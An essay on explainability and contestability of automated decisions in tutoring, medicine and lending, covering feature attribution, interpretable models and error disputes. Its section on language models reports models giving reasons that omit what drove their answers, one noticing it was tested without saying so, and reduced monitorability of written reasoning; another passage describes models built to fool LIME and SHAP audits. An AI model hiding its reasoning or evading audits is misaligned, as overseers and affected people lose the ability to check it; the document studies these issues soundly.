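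Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded by reorganising the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. It stored diseases in an explicit family tree and kept the strategy in separate, general rules, such as pursuing any unusual causes of a disease. The program could then relate a question to a plan that a student could reuse. The people who wrote the original rules spent many hours helping to untangle them. To supply medical reasons, another program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weak.

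William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, wrote the program itself instead of adding reasons to a finished one. Swartout supplied medical facts, for example that high blood calcium and the heart drug digitalis both make the heart more excitable, and general principles, such as lowering the dose when a finding makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN combined these into a dosing program and recorded each step. When a doctor asked why the program wanted the calcium level, XPLAIN could cite the danger that calcium and digitalis share. This reason reliably matched the code because XPLAIN had derived the code from it.

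This works only where someone can state the causes, so XPLAIN could not have justified lithium. Even a stated cause may be wrong. In the 1970s, Clancey and others thought of such reasons as objective proof that a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead described them as a record of why someone wrote the rule, which helps later readers to interpret and improve it. For example, if a hospital knows that a rule about a drug's dose rests on an old laboratory method, it can withdraw the rule when the method changes.

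### What doctors asked for

For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians around 1980 what a computer adviser should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 capabilities from −2 to +2.

| The system should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
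| Simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians would accept a system that was sometimes wrong, but they wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations. That makes sense for people who intend to overrule bad recommendations, although the experiments in the previous section suggest that clinicians often fail to overrule them.

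Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a sample of 149, most of whom did not reply. Enrolment seems to have made little difference here, since the groups that disagreed about the likely effects of computers did not differ on these demands. The larger limitation is that "explain" could mean replaying a rule, as MYCIN did, or justifying it medically, as XPLAIN did. The high rating for a system that understands its own knowledge suggests that many respondents wanted more than a replay, but the survey did not cover what patients wanted.

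### Dividing an output among its inputs

A neural network could also print every step behind a prediction. The printout would be faithful but useless, because it would list millions of multiplications and no named goals or conditions. Feature attribution leaves out most of that detail and reports each input's share of the prediction. SHAP calculates these shares with a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

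Suppose a credit model predicts the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. An applicant uses most of their credit limits and has a short credit file.

| What the model is given about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
| High card use only | 16% |
| Short file only | 12% |
| Both facts | 30% |

The two facts together raise the risk by 20 points. Shapley's formula adds them in each possible order and averages what each one contributes:

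share of card use = ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 12) = 12

share of short file = ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 8

The shares add up to 20, as they should. Separately, the facts add only 6 and 2 points. The other 12 points appear only when both facts are present, and the formula splits them equally between the two.

An applicant who reads "card use: 12 points" may assume that lowering card use to an ordinary level would lower the risk by 12 points. It would fall by 18 points, from 30 to 12 per cent, because the effect of the combination would disappear as well. The share correctly divides responsibility for the risk among the inputs, but the applicant wants to know how much a change would lower the risk. With 20 inputs there are also about a million possible combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

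The formula also requires a prediction for a person when the model has only one fact about them. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in the missing values, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. For example, a model might read only income and predict a risk of 30 per cent for low earners and 10 per cent for high earners. Half of all applicants are in each group, so the average prediction is 20 per cent. The data also contain postcodes, which the model ignores. One applicant has a low income and lives in a postcode where everyone else also has a low income.

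- If the software fills in the missing income from *all* applicants, knowing the postcode leaves the prediction at 20. Income gets the whole 10 points and the postcode gets none.
- If it fills in the income from applicants *in the same postcode*, the postcode alone already raises the prediction to 30. Income and postcode get 5 points each.

Filling in values from all applicants correctly shows which inputs the model uses, but it may test the model on combinations of facts that hardly ever occur. If the values come from similar people instead, the explanation shows what each fact indicates about the applicant, but it can include a fact the model never used. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different reasons if they fill in values differently.

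LIME can disagree with both. It generates cases close to the real one and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the model's outputs for them. The result can depend on the range of those cases, even when the software works correctly. On the invented scorecard from the section on recourse, an applicant who used 80 per cent of their card limits lost 70 points, as did everyone above 75 per cent. If LIME's cases range from 78 to 82 per cent, the points never change and card use gets a weight of zero, but if they range from 40 to 100 per cent, card use gets a large weight.

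Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most of them regularly saw explanation methods give conflicting results. They had no agreed way to choose between the methods.

A developer can also exploit the invented cases to hide what a model uses. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that based decisions on race for real records but switched to a harmless input when a record looked like one made up by LIME or SHAP. The explanations then often named the harmless input. An auditor who sees only the attributions can miss this discrimination, but comparing decisions for real people can still reveal it.

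### Maps of where a network looked

For scans, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which highlights parts of the image. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by replacing the numbers a network had learned with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything, and drawing the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same maps as before. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, and their maps look convincing because a person would also look at an object's edges.

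Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image the network used. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a chest X-ray on which the brightest area covers part of a lung and the border of the heart. The doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to cloudy lung tissue, the shape of the heart, or something no doctor would consider. Rudin made the same objection with a photograph of a husky. A person who saw only the map for "husky" would have taken it as good evidence, but the map for "flute" looked almost the same.

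Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that radiologists marked abnormal areas on chest X-rays more accurately than each of several saliency-map methods. This result is hard to interpret, because a map that highlights the wrong area may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network used the wrong part of the image.

Maps are better at revealing crude shortcuts. In 2018 Zech and colleagues used them to find that a network for reading chest X-rays drew on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Both the markers and the rates of pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the network could use the markers to predict pneumonia. This shortcut is easy to recognise on a map because a marker in the corner of the image is clearly not a symptom.

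Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, still list limited fidelity and the risk of misleading the reader among the main weaknesses of explanation methods. They consider these methods useful for finding bias and false correlations, provided that someone also validates the model.

### Models that people can read from the start

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that need no separate explanation. If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90 per cent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and a patient or borrower cannot tell which group they are in. This problem does not arise when the model itself is short enough to read.

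The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk is an example of the kind of case Rudin describes. The researchers found the asthma pattern by fitting another program, which produced readable rules, to the same records, not by examining the neural network. One of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing, and kept it away from patients because it might also contain mistakes that no rule had exposed.

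In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

A doctor can view each curve as a graph and see exactly what it contributes. The graphs showed the asthma effect and others that made no medical sense, such as a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain. The doctor can flatten a misleading curve and leave the rest alone. Deleting the asthma column before fitting the model would have been less reliable, because other inputs correlated with asthma could have picked up the same pattern.

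Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the additive model scored about 0.86. A random forest, which combines many decision trees in a way nobody can follow, scored about 0.85. In the 1990s, by contrast, the researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy when they chose a simple statistical model over the network.

A similar case arose in credit in 2018, when the credit-score company FICO released data on home-equity loans for a competition to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. It combined the inputs into subscales, such as one for past delinquency, and then combined the subscales into a risk score. A borrower could read the subscales much as a student reads skill bars.

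The most common reply is that this will not hold everywhere. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that machine learning has not consistently beaten well-specified statistical models at clinical prediction, especially in studies with small samples or weak validation. Some of the ties may therefore only mean that a complex model had too little data to show an advantage. Barbosa and colleagues, however, describe deep networks as the most accurate models in health care, and many of their examples are scans. The two reviews are compatible. Unlike a column of blood pressures, a single pixel has no meaning by itself, and a formula over a million pixels would be unreadable.

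The other objection to readable models is their cost. Rudin accepted that a good one can take more computing and expert time to build than a black box. A hospital that buys one program for a thousand patients a year may not be able to afford that, but a national lender has less reason to avoid it because it spreads the expense over millions of applications.

### Named concepts inside a network

Concept bottleneck models try to get named quantities out of images. They are the closest machine-learned counterpart to an open learner model. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for a network in two stages:

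image → named concepts → prediction

The first stage estimates things that a specialist would recognise, and the second may use only those estimates. One of the models graded arthritis from X-rays of the knee, with ten concepts that included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the second stage could be

grade = 0.4 + 1.0 × bone spurs + 1.5 × narrowing

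If the network rates the spurs at 0.8 and the narrowing at 0.6, the grade is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1. A radiologist who sees no narrowing can set that concept to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2. This works like an editable learner model, except that a professional makes the correction instead of the person described, since a patient could seldom judge whether a joint is narrow.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 grades compared with the ordinary network's 0.44. They did slightly worse in a test with 200 species of bird. Koh and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded correct values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the knees from just over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Real radiologists would make some mistakes, so this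 is the largest improvement to expect from their corrections.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that a concept's score can carry information about things other than the concept, a problem they called leakage. The first stage produces a number such as 0.80 for bone spurs, and small differences in that number can pass on other information. For example, 0.80 might come to mean "spurs, in an elderly patient" and 0.83 "spurs, in a young one". The second stage learns to use the difference, which improves the prediction, but the display still reads "bone spurs". If a radiologist then changes the value to exactly 1, the hidden information is lost, so a correct intervention can make the prediction worse.

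Designers can block much of this by forcing each concept to be yes or no, or by training the two stages separately. Both usually reduce accuracy somewhat. The size of the loss depends on whether the list of concepts covers what matters for the task, since the second stage receives only those concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) reported a related failure. They used saliency methods to trace which parts of an image a network used for each concept, and found that these parts often did not correspond to the concept. For example, a network may infer the colour of a bird's wing from its head because the two go together in the training pictures. The estimate will then be wrong for a bird with an unusual wing. This evidence has the weaknesses of saliency methods, but the risk is easy to understand. A knee model could similarly report joint narrowing for every patient with large spurs.

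Someone also has to label the concepts in thousands of images before training starts. Tutoring systems avoid this extra work because the teachers who write the exercises already know which skill each step requires. In medicine, such labels exist mainly where specialists have recorded them for research, as they had for the knee images.

### Lending on the order of events

In credit, the most readable inputs are summaries such as "use of credit limits". The instalment lender Affirm no longer relies only on these. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), it now runs a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, at US checkouts. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, and it has approved eligible customers whom Affirm's earlier models declined, including people with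 no FICO score.

This could help a borrower who had one bad year and then recovered, but it also makes the reasons for a decision harder to state. Suppose two people have each missed three payments in five years. One missed them early and has paid on time since, while the other missed the last three. "Missed payments" is true of both, but it leaves out the order, which may be why one was approved and the other refused. CALMsystem's chatbot also left out the order when it told a child how many questions they had got wrong but not which ones came last.

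An attribution method can give each event a share of the output instead. To calculate that share, it needs a version of the history without the event. If the event is a missed payment in March, the method can leave a gap, which may never have appeared in the network's training data, or insert an on-time payment, which measures the effect of missing the payment compared with paying on time, rather than with having no record. The full list of shares could also run to hundreds of entries. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026), an interview with Affirm's president, describes a model that learns from every purchase and repayment.

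One advantage of attribution by event is that it would point the borrower to something they can look up, such as "the payment you missed on 3 March", rather than to "missed payments" in general.

### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models can generate explanations in ordinary prose, which suits patients and borrowers better than a column of figures showing each factor's share in the decision. But a model generates an explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the answer.

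In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A maths teacher would have accepted that explanation because the method is correct, but it was not the method the model had used.

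Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem on a larger scale that year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. If a clinical assistant treated a senior doctor's remark in the notes the same way, its explanation would cite symptoms and usually leave out the remark.

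Newer models have not solved this, and in one respect they have made it harder, because a model that can work out more internally needs to write down less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

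Researchers have therefore tried to read a system's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried.

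Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method found cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The descriptions also revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that a model can infer from context. In lending, a model may infer an applicant's gender even if the application form has no field for it and the written reasons never mention it. Finding the trait inside the model does not prove that it influenced the decision, but an auditor then knows what to test.

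The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions. In principle, the two copies could pass information through odd word choices, much as a concept bottleneck can carry hidden information in decimals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and confirmed their main cases with other methods.

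Lindsey's update also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside a neural network, now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, and the concern that their outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of it. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

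Some evidence is more hopeful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. A neuron with a clear meaning is a little like a named skill. But a tutor uses a few dozen skills to choose the next exercise, whereas a language model has a vast number of neurons and spreads its knowledge of a single fact over many of them. A hospital that buys a large language model cannot expect to get anything like a skill list for it soon.

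Hospital staff can test the reason a model gives for a recommendation. If its explanation for recommending a scan cites the patient's weight loss, they can delete the weight loss from a copy of the notes and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model no longer recommends the scan, the weight loss mattered. If it still does, the other facts were enough without the weight loss, and the explanation has probably left out something the doctor should know.

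## Whether the person can find and correct an error

Even when a system accurately shows what it used, an error gets corrected only if someone notices it and produces evidence that the operator will accept. How hard this is depends on whether the person disputes a recorded fact, the inference the system draws from that fact, or the weight it gives the fact against everything else on file.

### Facts, inferences and weights

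xOLM, the mathematics system that lets students object to its judgements, keeps these disputes apart by laying out each judgement as an argument. Van Labeke, Brna and Morales (2007), in *Opening up the interpretation process in an open learner model*, borrowed the layout from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's scheme, the *data* are the facts someone starts from, the *claim* is the conclusion, and the *warrant* is the reasoning that connects them. *Backing* is whatever supports the warrant.

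In an example of how xOLM works, an imaginary student named Louise has to find the average slope of f(x) = 2x + 5 between x = 1 and x = 3. She tries 4/3 and 4 before she gets the right answer, 2. xOLM then puts her ability at Level II of four. If she keeps asking why, it shows her the evidence it used, then the details of each exercise, such as how well she did and how hard the exercise was meant to be. She can object to those details, to the use of the exercise as evidence, or to the overall judgement.

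A borrower whose file shows a missed payment can, at least in principle, raise the same three objections, and so can a patient whose record shows an allergy to penicillin. The program that recommends antibiotics at the patient's hospital has ruled out the usual drug.

| In dispute | Louise | The borrower | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded fact | "I gave one wrong answer, not two." | "I paid on time and the bank posted it late." | "That reaction was my sister's." |
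| The inference | "I misread the question, so it doesn't show that I can't do this." | "I was in hospital, so it doesn't show that I can't afford a loan." | "I had a virus that causes rashes, so it doesn't show that I'm allergic." |
| The weight | "One exercise shouldn't outweigh a term's work." | "One late payment shouldn't outweigh five good years." | "A mild rash in childhood shouldn't rule out the best drug for a serious infection." |

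Even xOLM let students challenge only part of how it weighed the evidence. They could not challenge the "data" node, which holds the system's combined estimate. The estimate spreads a total of 1 over *sets* of levels, so it can record uncertainty about the student's level as well as evidence for a particular level. Suppose it puts 0.5 on Level II, 0.3 on "II or III" and 0.2 on "anywhere from I to IV", which gives no information about the level. To choose a level, the program divides each share equally among the levels in its set. Level II gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, Level III gets 0.20, and Levels I and IV get 0.05 each. The average is 2.25, so the screen shows Level II.

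To dispute this step, a student would have to follow the arithmetic and the rule for merging one exercise with the next. Van Labeke and colleagues thought that explaining all this went well beyond the purpose of an open learner model. Louise can still reject the final judgement, and xOLM accepts her change if she insists, but this overrides the weighing without checking it for errors.

xOLM does calculate an "impact factor" for each piece of evidence, which is how far the estimate moves when the program leaves that piece out. Like attribution by event in credit, a figure of this kind would tell a borrower how much a missed payment counted, though not how much it ought to count.

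### What people notice

Bull, Dong and colleagues tested students with planted errors in *Can Students Edit their Learner Model Appropriately* (2008). Britland, one of the team, repeated the test with a finer scale in *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model* (2010). In the repeat, 20 students answered questions on six concepts in C programming. The program then showed them statements of the form "You believe X", each rated on a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe", and the students could change the ratings freely.

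The program falsified two of the six entries without telling the students. One showed a misconception where the student's answers had been sound, and the other credited the student with knowing a concept they had got wrong. Fifteen of the 20 students corrected the false misconception at least partly, and eight of them corrected it fully. None of the students changed the false credit. Britland reports the same pattern in earlier research with planted errors.

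Vanity may explain some of this, but Britland suggests another possible cause. A student who reads a correct statement about C may recognise it as correct and see nothing to change, even though their own answers contradicted it. Similarly, a borrower will probably notice a debt that isn't theirs but overlook one that is missing from the file, because there is no entry to look at.

The students' other edits also count against letting people overwrite estimates. In total, the students moved the scales by 163 points, of which 52 went towards correcting the false misconception. The other 111 changed entries that the program had not falsified, mostly in the students' favour. Judging by their answers, the students knew 2.15 of the six concepts on average, but the edited models showed 3.85 as known. Some students may have learned a concept from the program's study notes, in which case the edit was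 fair and the answers were out of date.

One-sided correction would matter to a lender too. Suppose that in 1,000 files, 50 overstate the borrower's debts by $2,000 and 50 understate them by $2,000, so the errors cancel out on average. If borrowers find and correct every overstatement but no understatement, the average file will understate debts by $100. The lender should still accept the corrections, since each one is right, but it will need its own checks to find the understatements.

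The largest careful study of credit files is the US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), which covers 1,001 volunteers and 2,968 of their reports from the three national credit reporting agencies. A study associate went through the reports with each volunteer and helped them identify mistakes. The volunteers then disputed any mistakes that might affect their credit standing, and FICO rescored the reports to show what difference the corrections made.

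Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, a law firm's summary, says that 26 per cent of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5 per cent had errors that could have meant worse terms on a loan or insurance. According to the FTC, about one in five of all the volunteers had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute. So most people who disputed something got at least one change, but for most of them the change did not affect the price of a loan.

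The study treats an error as confirmed if the agency changed the report. This can overcount errors, because an agency may delete an item that nobody verified in time, and undercount them, because it may keep an item that is wrong. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) reports that the FTC held follow-up interviews that year with 121 of the 179 people whose disputes had not ended in their favour. Thirty-seven now accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 still thought at least one item was wrong, but only 38 of them planned to continue disputing it. The interviews could not establish whether the consumers or the agencies were right.

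These people also had help that ordinary borrowers lack. A handout in the records of the Utah Legislature cites a 2012 CFPB finding that between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of people with active credit had disputed an item, far fewer than the 26 per cent who found something when an associate sat down with them. The two figures measure different things, and some people surely notice an error and decide it isn't worth disputing. US refusal notices have to mention the free report and the right to dispute it, according to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, but the gap suggests that most errors in credit files still go unchallenged.

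Complaints have since become far more common. The CFPB received about 3.2 million in 2024, more than four in five of which concerned credit reporting. One person can complain several times, and a complaint may be mistaken, so this count is a better measure of frustration with the process than of how many files are wrong.

Patients find errors at a similar rate. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems that let people read their visit notes. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 21 per cent reported a mistake, and 42 per cent of those considered it serious. The mistakes that patients rated very serious were most often about diagnoses, medical history, and medicines or allergies. Some patients found another person's information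 in their notes.

Only about one in five of the invited patients replied, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so. Nobody checked the reports against the facts, so some of the "mistakes" may have been disagreements with the doctor. The survey also can't show how many errors patients missed, because that would require planting errors for them to find. But most of the reported mistakes concerned things patients are well placed to know, such as which operations they have had. Patients also have a reason that students and borrowers lack to report errors whether they make them look better or worse than they are, because an allergy missing from the record can kill them.

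Telling a survey researcher about a mistake in a medical record is much easier than getting the record changed. Hanauer and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests*, reviewed seven years of formal requests at one US medical centre and found 818, from only 181 patients. The hospital approved about half. In more than a quarter of the requests, the patient wanted accurate information removed, and the hospital usually refused. Patients may have good reasons for such requests, such as an old psychiatric diagnosis that affects how doctors treat them, but they are not disputing a fact.

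### Why a tutor can settle a dispute in minutes

When a student disputes a rating, the tutoring program can set new questions with known answers, and the whole dispute might take five minutes. The algebra tutor's skill bar has a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20, so a right answer is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 times as likely from a student who has the skill as from one who lacks it. If the bar stands at 0.10, the odds that the student has the skill are 1 to 9. Three right answers in a row multiply those odds by 4.5³, or about 91, which brings them to roughly 10 to 1. The bar then rises to 0.91, even before the program allows for anything the student learned while answering.

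A borrower's monthly payments are much weaker evidence, because unreliable borrowers also pay on time in most months. Suppose a reliable borrower pays on time in 99 months out of 100 and an unreliable one in 95. Each on-time payment multiplies the odds that the borrower is reliable by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. To shift the odds as far as three right answers did for the student, the borrower would need 110 on-time payments in a row, which takes more than nine years. A missed payment is five times as likely from the unreliable borrower, so one missed payment cancels about 39 on-time ones. These rates are invented, and real lenders use other evidence as well, but any lender that waits for rare events such as missed payments will learn slowly.

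A refused applicant can't start to find an error in the lender's prediction, because without the loan there are no payments to observe. For the same reason, the lender can't find out whether its model is wrong about refused applicants as a group. If 1,000 people apply and the lender approves the 600 with the best scores, it has no payments to observe from the other 400.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
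| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Defaults the model predicts | 30 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Defaults if the lender had lent to everyone | 30 (5%) | 32 (8%) |
| Defaults in the lender's records | 30 | None, because there were no loans |

When the lender checks its model a few years later, the model looks accurate, because it predicted 30 defaults among the people who got loans and 30 occurred. The records don't show that it greatly overstated the risk of the 400 people who were refused, 368 of whom would have repaid. If the lender makes money whenever fewer than 10 per cent of borrowers default, lending to those 400 people would also have been profitable. A refused applicant who says the model overstated the risk is right, but neither the applicant nor the lender has the evidence to prove it.

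Exceptions can make the records misleading in the opposite direction. Suppose a manager overrules the model for 40 of the 400 because they have steady jobs, and two of the 40 default. The recorded default rate among people with low scores is then 5 per cent. But the manager chose the safest of them, and 30 of the other 360, or more than 8 per cent, would have defaulted.

The lender could find out by making loans to 100 of the 400, chosen at random. It should expect about 20 defaults if the model is right and about eight if the true rate is 8 per cent. This would cost money, and the lender would have to wait until the loans had had time to go wrong. The test would also settle the question only for the group. An applicant outside the 100 would still have no repayment record of their own, although they might benefit later from a better model.

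Hospitals usually see what happens to the people they turn away, at least if those people come back. But treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the asthma patients in the pneumonia records. If a patient rated at high risk of sepsis gets antibiotics and stays well, the rating may have been wrong or the antibiotics may have worked. Other outcomes take too long to observe. Nobody can check a prediction of one person's ten-year risk of a heart attack until that person has one or ten years have passed.

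Some medical tests are as quick as a tutor's. A specialist can often find out in a single visit whether the patient in the table is allergic to penicillin, using a skin test or a small supervised dose. Many people recorded as allergic turn out not to be. A quick test is possible because an allergy, unlike sepsis, is a lasting condition that a doctor can safely provoke, much as a teacher can test a skill by asking a question.

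### Correcting a model through its data

Professionals can sometimes correct errors that a patient can't. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets health workers change the records a model learns from, then refits the model to show them the effect. The model predicted diabetes from eight inputs, using 768 records of women of Pima heritage, and was initially right on about 80 per cent of test cases.

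Health workers could change the training data by hand, either by dropping an input or by setting upper and lower limits for its values. They could also pick from a list of problems the program had detected, such as extreme values, and let the program correct them.

The researchers randomly assigned 70 health workers, most of them under 30 and all from the network of one Slovenian university, to three versions of the screen. One version described the data, showing the spread of each input, warnings about odd values and an overall quality score. Another described the model, showing its most important inputs and main decision rules. A hybrid version showed both. Each person had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible.

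In the hybrid group, 16 of 18 people improved the model, and the group's final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. Bhattacharya and colleagues report success rates of 59.25 per cent for people who saw only the data and 40 per cent for people who saw only the model. Either these rates or the group sizes look swapped, because 59.25 per cent fits 16 of 27 and 40 per cent fits 10 of 25, but the paper puts 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group. The difference in final accuracy between those two groups was not statistically significant.

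Manual changes worked better than automatic ones in all three groups. With the hybrid screen, 75 per cent of manual attempts raised accuracy above its starting level, compared with 59 per cent of automatic attempts. People found the hybrid screen more demanding, but the three groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how well they understood the system.

The hybrid group's success may be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for leaving questions or tasks unfinished. The hybrid group ended up the smallest, and its screen was the most demanding, so the results may leave out some people who struggled with it. Participants could also try many settings and keep whichever scored highest on the same test cases, so part of the gain may be luck. Every group received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how much explanations helped compared with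 having none.

Interviews with 30 other health workers suggest that the data screen could help people find errors in the records. The records contain many zeros for measurements that cannot be zero in a living person, and one participant reasoned that the fault probably lay with the system and not with the patients. Disputing recorded facts in this way takes medical knowledge but no knowledge of machine learning. Lists of important inputs were less useful, because participants judged importance by their own training. One called glucose the most important input and said that nurses wouldn't consider insulin important, although some specialists might.

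Even professionals disagree about weights. Six of the ten interviewees who saw only the model screen were wary of changing the data manually because they feared making predictions worse. Some wanted a group of nurses and doctors to approve each change. Their caution makes sense, because dropping an input changes the prediction for every future patient, whereas a tutor that accepts Louise's correction changes only her rating. EXMOS also can't correct an entry about a particular patient. If a nurse excludes impossible blood pressures from the training data, the model may improve, but someone still needs to correct the record of a patient whose blood pressure is listed as zero.

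### Which disputes carry over

Disputes about recorded facts carry over best to both lending and medicine. A bank statement can prove that a payment arrived on time, and a laboratory can trace a sample, without anyone waiting to see who defaults or falls ill. The evidence suggests that people who can see the items on file will find a useful number of errors, especially with help, but will miss many omissions and many errors in their favour.

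The practice of letting people dispute inferences carries over to medicine fairly well, because a clinician can listen to the patient's explanation and often check it, as with the penicillin rash. It carries over to lending only where someone has the authority to set an item aside. A borrower can prove that they were in hospital when they missed a payment, but a scorecard has no column for that, and the lender can't quickly test whether people with that excuse are good risks. The lender has to make a judgement, with an obvious reason to be sceptical of excuses.

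A single borrower or patient usually can't win a dispute about how much a piece of evidence should count. In a tutor, a student who thinks an old exercise counts for too much can answer new questions until it hardly matters. But working out how much a missed payment should count against a borrower requires data on the outcomes of thousands of borrowers, including people like those the lender refuses. An individual complaint can prompt a lender or hospital to look into the question, but it can't answer it.

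Medicine has one important exception, because how much risk to accept is partly for the patient to decide. The patient who wants penicillin despite a mild childhood rash may accept the hospital's estimate of how likely a reaction is and still prefer that risk to a weaker drug.

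## Whether seeing the model helps people act

A person who sees an accurate estimate has nothing to dispute, but may want to improve what it measures. Open learner models exist largely to help students do this, and in some of the experiments described earlier, students who saw their models learned more. Researchers have tried much the same thing by showing people their credit scores or health risks, in one case with more than 400,000 people.

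Some of these studies measure how informed, satisfied or sure people feel. Others test whether people have understood, for example by having them state their own risk, and others record what people do afterwards, such as paying on time or giving up smoking. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others. Students who received explanations of a tutor's hints, for instance, trusted the hints more but did not learn significantly more.

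### Prompting borrowers to look at their score

In June 2015 the US student-loan company Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO score on its website. The page worked as a simple inspectable model, showing the score, where it fell in the range of possible scores, and two reason codes.

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used the launch for an experiment with 406,994 borrowers, whose average age was 25. About 90 per cent, chosen at random, received a quarterly email saying that an updated score was available. The rest received no emails but could still find the page themselves. For privacy reasons, the emails did not contain the score.

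The table gives the results after one year. It leaves out 37,393 borrowers whose emails stopped early.

| | Borrowers without emails | Effect of sending emails | Implied effect of viewing the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had viewed the page | 12.4% | +8.1 points | |
| Had an account at least 30 days overdue in the past six months | 17.5% | −0.7 points | −9.0 points |
| Average FICO score | 676 | +0.7 | +8.2 |
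| Score of 620 or more | 82.2% | +0.4 points | +5.1 points |

Sending emails had a small but reliable effect. It reduced the number of people with an overdue account by about 2,400 among the 326,609 borrowers in the main email group. Fewer than half of the group opened any of the emails in the first year.

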